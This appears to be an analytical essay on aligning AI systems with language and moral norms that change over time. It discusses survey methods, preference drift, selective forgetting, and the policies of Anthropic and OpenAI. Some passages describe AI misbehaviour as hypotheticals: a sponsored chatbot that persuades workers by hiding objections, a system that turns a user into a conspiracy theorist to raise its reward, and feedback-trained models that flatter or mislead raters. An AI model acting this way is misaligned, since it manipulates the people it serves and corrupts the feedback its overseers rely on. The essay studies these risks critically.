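Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how m changes as the number of users grows. If the AI treats its users as a poll, with a total weight of 1 shared among them, then (N − 1) × m is 1, and lock-in requires k above 1, which means that people trust the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues themselves note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

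Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. After 200 rounds, opinion on all four had gathered near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority and were given no new facts about the topic. Qiu and colleagues list adding such facts as future work.

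Qiu and colleagues took their real-world data from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of ideas in the users' messages, mainly ideas about morality, politics and religion, and predicted that it would fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4, but on their main measure it rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

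They also predicted that the trend would turn downwards whenever a new version, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, it did at all three updates they could test. They then followed the most active 1 per cent of users while controlling for other influences. All six measures of diversity trended downwards after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not.

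Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in more than its human data, and it may attract different users or tasks. Messages also reflect what people ask about, which can become less varied without any change in their beliefs. Systematic reviews of the nearest precedent, echo chambers in recommender systems, have also been inconclusive. Qiu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a browser extension would alter chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users.

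The hypothesis only partly fits language. Correct English is not an unknown number that speakers are all trying to measure, so a community cannot lock in a false version of it. But the community could keep an old form that it would otherwise have dropped. Neither model includes the kind of resistance that "delve" met.

Permanent lock-in is easier to produce if usage has a tipping point. In the earlier example, everyone adopted a form once 30 per cent of the others had, so a share of 31 per cent was enough to start the change. Now suppose people judge that share from everything they read, and a model writes a fifth of it. If the model's old training data lead it to use the form only 7 per cent of the time, people see the form in 0.8 × 31 + 0.2 × 7, or about 26 per cent of cases, and nobody else switches. People would be less likely to resist this than they were to resist "delve", because they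 would have no unfamiliar word to notice.

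## Telling a change in norms from noise, error and manipulation

Many people type "recieve", but nearly all of them would correct it if a friend pointed it out. Someone who says "This is my friend Jay, I met them at work" will usually keep "them" when challenged, and can explain why. The two forms could be equally common in a corpus, so frequency alone does not show whether a form is a widespread mistake or part of a new standard. It helps to ask the people who use it whether they would correct it.

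Corrections do not conclusively show whether a usage is a mistake. Before 2017, Paula Froke of the AP changed her own singular "they" to follow a house rule, though English speakers had used it for centuries. A learner that looked only at corrections would have classed singular "they" with misspellings like "recieve". A mistake can also become standard once people stop correcting it. "Apron" was "napron" until enough English speakers mistook "a napron" for "an apron", and nobody corrects it today.

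A learner has to find out what people accept, and ask again later to see whether that has changed. But people also change their answers for many other reasons.

### Why answers change

Tomašev and colleagues list cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in conditions as ways in which values change. Answers can also change when values have not. Suppose researchers ask whether an employer may read its workers' chat messages, and approval rises from 40 to 50 per cent in two years. Several explanations are possible:

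| Explanation | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | More people clicked at random the second time | Repeat some questions in one session and include some with an obvious answer |
| A different sample | The later group had more managers in it | Ask the same people both times |
| Different wording | "Read" became "review" | Keep the wording fixed |
| Reflection | People noticed that their old answer conflicted with their other views | Ask for reasons |
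| New circumstances | A wave of fraud made monitoring more useful | Describe a specific case, with the same facts both times |
| Persuasion | Employers ran a campaign | Record what people read and heard |

New circumstances are easy to mistake for a new norm. People may have always believed that employers should be allowed to read messages to prevent serious crime, and now think such crime is common. Their standard is the same, but they are applying it to different circumstances.

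Wording affects people's ratings most when they have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers have hardly asked whether the ratings they collect are preferences at all. A content-moderation model, for example, could learn its raters' sensitivity to wording instead of a stable public standard. If developers use a reward model in place of people, an apparent change in norms may come from the model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that such models can reverse a preference when text is reworded without changing its meaning.

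Asking the same people twice removes differences between samples, but it misses generational change. Suppose 2 per cent of a community dies or leaves each year, and 20 per cent of this group approved of a practice. If 80 per cent of their replacements approve, approval rises by 0.02 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 1.2 percentage points a year, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers need both a panel, a fixed group they question repeatedly, and fresh samples of the current community.

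### A retest with 1,000 people

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people about the employer, and 400 approve. A year later they ask the same people again. In one possible result, 60 people switch to approval and 60 switch away from it. In another, 150 switch to approval and 50 switch away.

| | 60 switch each way | 150 switch to approval, 50 away |
|---|---|---|
| Approve both times | 340 | 350 |
| Switch to approval | 60 | 150 |
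| Switch away from approval | 60 | 50 |
| Disapprove both times | 540 | 450 |
| People who changed their answer | 12% | 20% |
| Approval in the second round | 40% | 50% |
| McNemar's statistic | 0 | 50 |

In the 60–60 case, 12 per cent of people have changed their answer, but the norm has not moved. Careless answers alone could produce this result. If everyone had a fixed view but mistakenly gave the opposite answer 6.4 per cent of the time, about 12 per cent would answer differently in the two rounds. They would be equally likely to make the mistake in either round, so switches in one direction would roughly cancel out switches in the other.

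McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, checks whether they do. If b people switch to approval and c switch away, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

People who gave the same answer twice do not affect the statistic. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. For the 150–50 case it is 100²/200 = 50, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

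The test can still mislead, because noise does not always cancel out. Suppose all 1,000 people pay attention in the first round, but 30 per cent are bored in the second and answer at random. Of the 400 who approved, 120 guess and 60 of them switch to disapproval. Of the 600 who disapproved, 180 guess and 90 of them switch to approval. Approval rises from 40 to 43 per cent, and the statistic is 30²/150 = 6. The shift is statistically significant, but it comes entirely from random answers. Guessing moves any result towards an even split, so researchers have to check attention in every round.

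A statistic of zero can also hide real changes of mind. The 60 people who switched to approval might all be over 50, and the 60 who switched away from it might all be under 30. The overall norm would be unchanged, but the community would have begun to divide by age.

### Repeated moral decisions

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues at Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers gave eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, years of life to be gained, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis.

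Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, on average 45 hours apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. Each session also had two attention checks, in which one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the checks.

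When these people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult, and those who weighed more facts changed their answers more often. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes were not just random noise.

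That seems right, but it does not mean that people's moral views had changed. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving may choose differently each time without changing their mind. The measure also combines repeats within a session of about 22 minutes with repeats several days apart. A reversal within 22 minutes is unlikely to be moral change, so reporting the two separately would have given a useful estimate of the noise. Like the 12 or 20 per cent in the retest example, and unlike McNemar's statistic, the measure does not show whether the group moved in one direction.

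Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often that person's models agreed on 10,000 new comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then split participants at the median for answer stability and for model stability: 147 people had stable answers and stable models, 153 had neither, and 104 had only one.

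AI had more trouble predicting the people whose answers and models were both unstable. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the group that was stable on both measures. With GPT-2, an old language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points, but GPT-2 was less accurate than the small networks for every group. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, since no model can consistently predict a person who gives different answers to the same question.

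Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the unstable group, errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests, and the fourth just missed statistical significance. Noise at a constant level would make a model inaccurate, but not steadily worse. Something about these people's decisions was changing, though it could have been either their attention or their values.

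The same ambiguity affects the people with stable answers, who came to rely more on whichever fact they considered most important. Their choices would look the same whether they were working out what they thought, in which case an AI system should follow the later choices, or were tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case it should follow the earlier ones.

Keswani and colleagues therefore object to training an AI system on judgments that people gave only once. Which judgments the system should follow depends on why people changed them, and a record of choices does not include the reasons. The right technical remedy also depends on the reason. Giving recent choices more weight, as Son and colleagues do, suits a real change of view, while methods designed for noisy data suit carelessness. A developer who picks the wrong method will either train the system on people's mistakes or ignore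 their changes of view.

They also recommend asking people for their reasons. This should help, but people do not always know how they decide. Participants with stable answers tended to use few facts but reported that several others had mattered to them. The study covered only days, and its participants were members of the public answering questions about imaginary patients. It shows that a single round of moral judgments is unreliable, but it provides little evidence about how fast moral norms change.

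### Forgetting only what has changed

A developer who is confident that something has changed must still decide how much of the old data to discard. Sliding windows and fading weights discard all old judgments at the same rate, whatever they are about. But when a user starts to prefer long answers, their old judgments about accuracy probably still hold.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, try to make a system forget selectively. PEARL chooses which of several chatbots' answers to show a user, then learns from the user's rating of that answer. A small neural network turns each combination of user and answer into a list of 128 numbers, g, and predicts the rating. A matrix, A⁻¹, records how uncertain the system is about different kinds of combination. Its uncertainty about one answer is

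σ = √(gᵀA⁻¹g)

In the standard method that PEARL builds on, each new rating reduces the uncertainty about similar combinations, and nothing raises it again. If a user's taste changes, the system stays confident in its outdated prediction and has little reason to try anything else. PEARL adds three steps:

1. It keeps a running average, ε, of the size of its errors for each user. The latest error counts for 70 per cent of this average.
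2. If a new error is larger than the average so far, it adds η × error² × ggᵀ to A⁻¹, where η is a small constant. This raises the uncertainty about similar combinations and leaves unrelated ones alone. A cap stops the uncertainty from exceeding its level before any training.
3. It picks the answer with the highest value of predicted rating + γ × ε × σ, where γ is another constant. It therefore experiments more with users whom it has been predicting badly.

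Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and the average error for a user is 0.1. PEARL predicts a rating of 0.9 for a short answer, but the user gives it 0.3. The error of 0.6 raises the average to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45, and PEARL's uncertainty about short answers for this user increases. If the next error is only 0.1, the average falls back to about 0.2.

PEARL would have responded the same way if the user had pressed the wrong button. After one rating, it cannot distinguish a slip from a change of taste. But it becomes less certain and tries alternatives, which is sensible when either could explain the rating.

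To test the method, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They trained the system on half of the ratings. They then reversed all the ratings of some users, so that the answers these users had liked best became the ones they liked least. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers after ten passes through the remaining data:

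| Users with reversed ratings | PEARL | PEARL without step 2 | Always picking the highest prediction | No learning after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 |

When 75 per cent of users had reversed their ratings, the system that stopped learning did worse than random choice (0.537). Forgetting everything at the same rate also worked badly. When half had reversed them, the best sliding window scored 0.560, and fading scored up to 0.614. When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL did about as well as always picking the highest prediction.

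PEARL's advantage took time to appear. After one pass through the data, it was ahead of always picking the highest prediction only when 75 per cent of users had reversed. It was about equal at 50 per cent and significantly worse at 25 per cent. Real users will not rate the same answers ten times, so the results after one pass may better reflect how PEARL would perform in practice. In a test where 75 per cent of users changed gradually over three passes, PEARL finished 3.6 percentage points ahead of always picking the highest prediction but only 0.2 points ahead of the version without step 2, so nearly all of the gain came from experimenting more with badly predicted users.

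The simulated change also doesn't match the problem PEARL is meant to solve. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if a change affects about 5 of the 128 dimensions, uniform forgetting creates roughly 25 times as much uncertainty as necessary. But their experiment reversed everything about a user's taste at once, including any preference for accurate answers. It therefore tests whether PEARL can forget what it learned about some users while keeping what it learned about others, but not whether it can forget one of a user's preferences and keep the rest.

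They left out drift that continues indefinitely, which they consider unrealistic because people's preferences settle. One person's preferences may settle, but the standard for a living language keeps changing.

When moral norms change, a system that forgets selectively has to know which old judgments conflict with the new ones. *Beyond Static Models* warns that an answer people newly prefer in one field or culture may violate earlier safety assumptions. It describes the task as continually deciding which values to preserve, update or apply only in certain contexts. Prediction errors can show where old and new judgments disagree, but not which of them should be kept.

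### Collecting judgments over time

Developers usually ask for ratings immediately after a chatbot answers, before anyone has followed the advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking again later. Its browser extension, BITE, detects conversations on nine topics, such as shopping, travel and homework, and prompts the user to rate the answer. If the user later opens an email on the same topic with similar wording, they may have acted on the advice, so BITE prompts them for a new rating. The user can also choose to share which websites they visited in between.

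In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 such conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their rating of how far they trusted the answer fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because the researchers' own test gave a p-value of 0.045, and trust was the only one of the five qualities they tested that passed the usual threshold of 0.05. McNemar's formula gives a much stronger result, 24²/40 = 14.4, but it assumes independent answers, and one sceptical participant could have supplied many of the 32 falls.

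The reasons participants gave are more informative than the statistics. One had confidently told coworkers about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. Another said they had followed a chatbot's recipe, found it confusing and ended up with less food than expected. They had not rated that conversation through BITE. Both participants had learned more about the chatbot's answer and judged it by the same standard for good advice as before.

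Later judgments like these are valuable because they are better informed. A system that treated them as drift would wrongly infer that people now want something different from a recipe, when they had always wanted one that worked. This is a practical reason for Demski's requirement that a learner be able to reinterpret old feedback, since an early rating can be an honest report from someone who hasn't yet tried the advice.

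Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the later ratings reflect better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight. Their questions may also have changed the answers. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them, and they became more critical of it. A control group that received only the later question would help measure this effect.

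A study of norms would have to run for years instead of two weeks. It would need both a panel and fresh samples. Researchers would have to repeat some questions within a session, and record people's reasons and what they had read or heard about the issue. This would cost much more than buying a batch of ratings once, and participants would have to give up a good deal of privacy.

### Argument and manipulation

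Suppose such a study finds the larger shift in the retest example, with 150 people switching to approval of the employer and 50 switching away from it. If the participants paid attention, the wording stayed the same, and new samples show a similar rise, then the norm has moved.

These figures could result from a long public debate in which unions and employers published their evidence, people heard both sides, and more of them came to think that monitoring was justified. They could also result if the employers' association paid for a chatbot that thousands of workers used, and for months it exaggerated the risk of fraud and left out every objection. McNemar's statistic is 50 in both cases. A moving average would follow both shifts equally well, and PEARL would discard the old judgments in both.

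The problem is worse when the system learning a norm also caused it to change, because the system then gets credit for satisfying preferences it produced. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this objection to any definition of alignment as satisfying the preferences people express, because such a definition cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that obtain agreement by shaping what people want.

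If researchers assign the chatbot to some workers at random and those workers change their views more than the others, the chatbot caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated them, because accurate evidence could have the same effect. To judge that, someone has to read the chatbot's messages and check whether their claims were true, what they left out and whether they disclosed who was paying.

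The researchers could also tell the 150 people how the chatbot had selected its material, and then ask them a third time. If most of them switched back, that would be good evidence that they did not endorse how they had reached their view. If most did not switch back, the result would be harder to interpret, because some may have found independent reasons to approve and others may be unwilling to admit that a machine misled them.

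For most questions of linguistic correctness, it doesn't matter how a usage came to be accepted. "Apron" came from a mistake, and it is correct because English speakers accept it. Even if a company had spread the word by deceit, people who say "apron" today would be speaking correctly. But many people would say that acceptance of an employer's right to read private messages does not count if employers obtained it by hiding the objections.

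## What an aligned system should do when norms change

If every writer of English adopted "recieve" tomorrow and nobody corrected it, it would soon be the right spelling. Moral norms do not seem to work this way. If every citizen of a country came to accept the torture of prisoners, most people elsewhere would say that torture was still wrong there.

### Where the comparison with language fails

Even young children distinguish conventions from moral rules. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children whether certain acts would be all right if their school had no rule against them. Children tended to say that it would then be fine to call a teacher by her first name, but that hitting another child would still be wrong.

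Adults are less consistent. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked people about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Far more of them accepted the whipping in a story set three hundred years ago, when it was legal and customary, than in one set today. They may have meant that custom made it right, or only that custom made the officer less blameworthy.

Some moral relativists think that acceptance settles what is right within a society. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote in 1934 that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits". If so, the comparison with language is nearly exact. The usual objection is that this makes moral reformers wrong by definition. It is easy to accept that the first people to say "an apron" were making a mistake until enough others said it too. It is very hard to accept that an opponent of slavery, in a society that approved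 of it, was mistaken until enough people agreed with her.

Later relativists have a better answer. Gilbert Harman argued in 1975 that moral obligations rest on an implicit agreement about how people will treat one another. An agreement can commit people to more than they have noticed, so a reformer may be right that slavery breaches principles the slaveholders themselves accept. David Wong holds that more than one morality can be true, but that any true morality must let people live and cooperate together, which rules some out. Conventionalists in the tradition of David Hume claim more narrowly that the rules of property and promising are human inventions, which bind people because others generally keep them. This is persuasive about when a sale becomes final, but much less so about torture, because the victim's reason to object does not depend on what everyone else is doing.

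A developer who trains a system to follow current approval on every moral question is acting as if a view like Benedict's were true, since only such a view makes general approval decisive. If a moral standard exists independently of opinion, it does not drift, and a change in moral opinion either corrects an error or introduces one. The learner then faces Demski's problem, the lack of a gold standard, even if opinion never changes again. On Harman's view the standard can drift, but a survey cannot establish that it has, since people can be wrong about what they have agreed to.

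### Norms that lie closer to language

Forms of address are the clearest case. Until the 1960s, Swedes commonly addressed strangers and superiors by title, in the third person. Within a decade or so, nearly everyone had switched to "du", the familiar word for "you". A system trained on Swedish text from 1955 would have sounded very stiff by 1975, and nobody would have had a good reason to keep it that way. The norm fits Lewis's definition of a convention, because people use the form others expect and would have been content with a different one.

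Politeness is mostly like this, because the words that show respect change all the time, but it is based on a much more stable moral norm that people are owed respect. A word can be established English and still demean the people it refers to, if they object to it and everyone else keeps using it. Whether a name for a group is polite therefore depends especially on what the group's own members think of it.

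Privacy norms are more mixed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context, so a patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to an employer. Some norms are local. Norwegians can look up one another's declared income, which many people elsewhere would regard as an intrusion. But other privacy norms protect people from those with power over them, and general acceptance counts for less in these cases. An employer who reads workers' messages gains an advantage over them even if everyone is used to it.

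### Four policies and two cases

A developer could adopt any of these policies towards changing norms:

- keep the norms of the training date;
- follow current norms;
- follow the outcome of a fair or lawful procedure;
- keep a fixed core of norms, and revise the rest with human approval.

One test case is a polite term that becomes an insult. Doctors adopted "mental retardation" in the twentieth century partly because older clinical terms, such as "imbecile" and "moron", had become insults. The new term then became an insult too. Suppose a school uses a model with a 1985 training cutoff to write to the parents of disabled pupils.

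The other case is an invented city where the share of residents who think landlords should be free to refuse members of a religious minority rises from 20 to 65 per cent in five years. The minority makes up 8 per cent of the city's population. Careful surveys of the sort described earlier confirm that opinion has changed. A letting agency that uses an AI assistant to answer applicants wants it to turn away members of the minority.

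| Policy | The term that became an insult | The turn against a minority |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the norms of the training date | The system goes on insulting people | It treats applicants equally, if people did so at its training date |
| Follow current norms | It changes the term | It helps to exclude the minority |
| Follow a lawful procedure | It may wait years for an official change | It refuses until the law changes, then complies |
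| Follow a fair procedure | It changes the term if the procedure covers such changes | It refuses, if the procedure protects minorities |
| Keep a fixed core and revise the rest | It changes the term once someone approves | It refuses, if the core covers equal treatment |

Keeping the old norms protects the minority only by luck. An American system trained in 1950 would have learned that landlords commonly refused tenants because of their race, a practice that federal law did not generally forbid until 1968.

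A developer who follows current norms still has to decide whose norms count. For the insulting term, the people it describes are the natural choice. In the housing case, the agency, the landlords and the applicants all have a claim. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes into account everyone the system affects. An assistant that turns applicants away for the agency is directly aligned. Whether it is socially aligned depends on how much weight the applicants' interests get, which can't be determined from a 65 per cent majority.

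Official procedures can be slow to adopt new terms. The Arc, an American disability organisation, dropped "retarded" from its name in 1992, but Congress did not replace "mental retardation" in federal statutes until Rosa's Law of 2010. A procedure can avoid most of this lag by setting a general principle, such as using the names people choose for themselves, and letting current usage determine the specific words.

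A fixed core seems to do best in the housing case, but someone has to interpret it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied, and that a substantial part of the preference data developers collect involves principles that conflict or do not favour either answer. Suppose the core includes the rule "treat people equally". The agency may reply that it treats all faiths equally by helping each to live among its own members. A core can also contain a mistake, which the policy would then preserve. If the people who approve revisions come from the same city, most of them may favour the exclusion.

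A developer can treat different kinds of norms differently. A system can sensibly follow current usage for forms of address, but equal access to housing needs stronger protection than current public opinion provides. Sorting the norms is difficult because people campaigning to exclude others may well present the exclusion as a question of manners.

### Earlier, current and later standards

Following current norms is riskier still when the system can influence them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for a single person in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their notation, θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning the preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an outcome. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person whose θ changes can judge the same action good on Monday and bad on Friday.

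In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first and rates this action at −100. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of it at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, the best action depends on which Bob does the judging:

- By Bob's current standard at each step, converting him costs 100 once and then gains 100 every time. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should convert him.
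- By his final standard, even the first step counts as +100, so conversion pays immediately.
- By his initial standard, the system should leave him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system should keep him one. If he later lost interest, it should draw him back in.

Carroll and colleagues call the last result lock-in. But judging by the initial standard can still change people. In their second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every day at −10.

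Existing methods resemble some of these choices. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use the user's current standard at each step. Training on human feedback is closer to using the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, but this lets a model score well by flattering or misleading them.

Making a system plan less far ahead prevents forms of influence that take many steps to work, but it is not a reliable solution. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon would let the system account for that loss, but would also give it a reason to manipulate users slowly.

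Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | Standard that judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at that step | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Their standard at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Their standard at the start | Can cause lock-in, or a life the person comes to hate |
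| Natural shifts | The standard they would have had by then without the AI | Gives up on helping people to improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Their current standard, but the AI must not alter how it develops | May allow the system to do very little |
| Myopic | Their current standard, looking one step ahead | Limits the system and still permits clickbait |
| Privileged | One standard that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
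| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. It accepts a system only if the system is at least as good as doing nothing by each of these standards. It then rules out any option if another is better by one standard and no worse by the others. In Bob's case, it allows only leaving him alone, because his two selves disagree about every other option.

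Three of the four policies closely resemble entries in this table. Keeping the norms of the training date resembles initial reward, following current norms resembles real-time reward, and a fixed core resembles a privileged standard. Following a fair procedure has no counterpart, because none of the eight directly assesses how a person came to change. Carroll and colleagues find that they can retell Bob's story with the same rewards so that the influence seems desirable. For example, the material might be a good education that he resisted at first. The rewards alone therefore cannot show whether an influence was legitimate.

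The examples are deliberately tiny, and they show that each objective can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume we know what would happen if the AI did nothing. That is hard to estimate for one user, and it may have no clear meaning for a society in which nearly everyone uses AI. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

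Later research has addressed the problem but not settled it. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists change over time as one of three core challenges for alignment. Tomašev and colleagues, whose DeepMind model showed how an assistant can keep people near their old values, cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves together. Under that proposal, showing Bob the theories would be worth 100w − 100(1 − w) per step, where w is the weight of his converted self. This is positive whenever w exceeds a half. If a self's weight depends on how long it lasts, the system can raise w by converting Bob early.

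### Learning from past moral change

A system could instead try to anticipate how norms will change. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "progress alignment". It warns that AI systems trained on today's judgments could entrench today's moral blind spots, as a system trained when slavery was accepted might have done.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's writing. They used these 18 models as stand-ins for the people of each century, asked them about moral dilemmas and worldviews, and summarised each model's answers as 19 numbers. An AI system then moves through the centuries, learning from each stand-in's preferences, and faces three tests. In PG-Follow, it has to match the values of the current century. In PG-Predict, it scores better for matching the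 values of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, it also influences the stand-ins, and its score depends on how far their values move towards those of later centuries.

One kind of method simply retrains the system on each new century's preferences. Another extends the trend in past preferences and trains on the forecast. The table gives the best result for each, and scores are comparable only within a row:

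| Test | Reinforcement learning, latest preferences | Reinforcement learning, forecast | DPO, latest preferences | DPO, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| PG-Predict | 23.3 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| PG-Coevolve | 38.6 | Failed | 36.7 | 39.0 |

Forecasting helped reinforcement learning on the first two tests, apparently because it made training more stable. It did not help DPO on either test, including the one designed to reward prediction. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also say their stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited degree, and the texts are almost entirely in English.

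Qiu and colleagues avoid assuming which direction counts as progress, so their scoring measures it by closeness to whatever people believed later. This works only if later values are better. In the housing case, a system that extended the five-year trend would favour exclusion even more strongly than the residents do. Trends also reverse. The prominence of religion in the historical texts peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth, so someone who extended the earlier trend would have expected it to keep rising.

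### Fair procedures

Forecasts and surveys both leave out how a norm came to change, which a fair procedure is supposed to control. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles.

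In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. They argue that two common targets, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify the system to the people it affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse, and it expresses the hope that more participatory processes will develop.

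This suits changing norms rather well, because a society can run the process again, and the new principles then have the same claim to authority as the old ones. It also explains what was wrong with the employers' chatbot in the earlier example. The chatbot hid every objection from the workers it persuaded, so their approval did not come from a fair process, however many of them approved.

But the answer in the housing case depends on the rules of the process. A simple majority vote would exclude the minority, while a rule requiring unanimity would protect it but also block almost every other change. Gabriel has proposed the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance as one way to choose. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that people in this thought experiment select principles without knowing what position they will occupy in society. A resident who had an 8 per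 cent chance of being unable to rent a home would have a strong reason to reject the exclusion, regardless of the polls.

No such process governs AI systems today. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) conclude that neither crowdsourcing, feedback training nor training on a written constitution can justify a system's answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree morally, or make those answers politically legitimate. Hiring more raters would therefore not make feedback training a fair procedure.

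### Does a moving target make alignment the wrong goal?

Großmann thinks these difficulties count against alignment as a complete solution to AI safety. Human values vary between people, change over time and respond to AI systems themselves, so they do not provide one fixed target. Großmann finds fair process more plausible than a single correct set of values, but says we would then have to define a fair process instead of finding the right values.

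The best argument for defining a system's goal by a procedure instead of by fixed values is that agreement on a procedure can be easier to reach. People who disagree deeply about religion or taxes often accept the same courts and elections. The goal can also change without becoming undefined, as correct English does, so change by itself is not the obstacle. The argument is weaker for moral norms, because people dispute whether the community's verdict is the standard at all.

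Großmann also argues that developers should judge a system by a target they fixed in advance, not by what people later think of its actions. By this standard, a system that used "mental retardation" in letters while the term was still polite was not misaligned, though a system that does so now is. That result is fair.

The stronger argument is that aligned systems may still produce bad results together. Großmann cites experiments on opinion in groups of AI agents, in which pressure to conform could drive a population towards the opposite of each agent's own default. If thousands of assistants each tried to follow current norms, but learned those norms partly from one another's output, they could drift away from what people accept even though each did what its developer intended. Großmann therefore recommends continually monitoring AI's effects on society, and treats alignment as one form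 of risk control among several.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Two developers have published long documents about how their models should behave. Both documents come closest to the policy of a fixed core with human approval for the rest, except that the developer gives the approval.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists a few hard constraints that no instruction or argument should override, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. It leaves most other matters to the model's judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to treat ethics as an open inquiry but to behave conventionally by default, and to take a conclusion that conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. The company expects to revise the text and has asked Claude models for comments on it.

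OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then those of users. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that businesses or users may change. OpenAI publishes dated versions of the document. In 2025 it compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people around the world. The comparison suggested changes, and OpenAI's staff chose some of them to adopt.

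Neither company has written a test for deciding that a community's norm has changed. This probably matters little for a term that becomes an insult, since retraining and a general instruction to be respectful should be enough. The housing case is harder because Anthropic's rule against businesses using Claude for illegal discrimination against its users would no longer protect the applicants if parliament made the exclusion legal. Claude would then have to weigh other values on Anthropic's list, such as equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups, against the agency's instructions. OpenAI stated in 2025 that it would not allow its models to be used for persecution or for targeted or large-scale exclusion, whether or not the law permits it. Somebody would still have to decide whether one letting agency's policy amounts to that.
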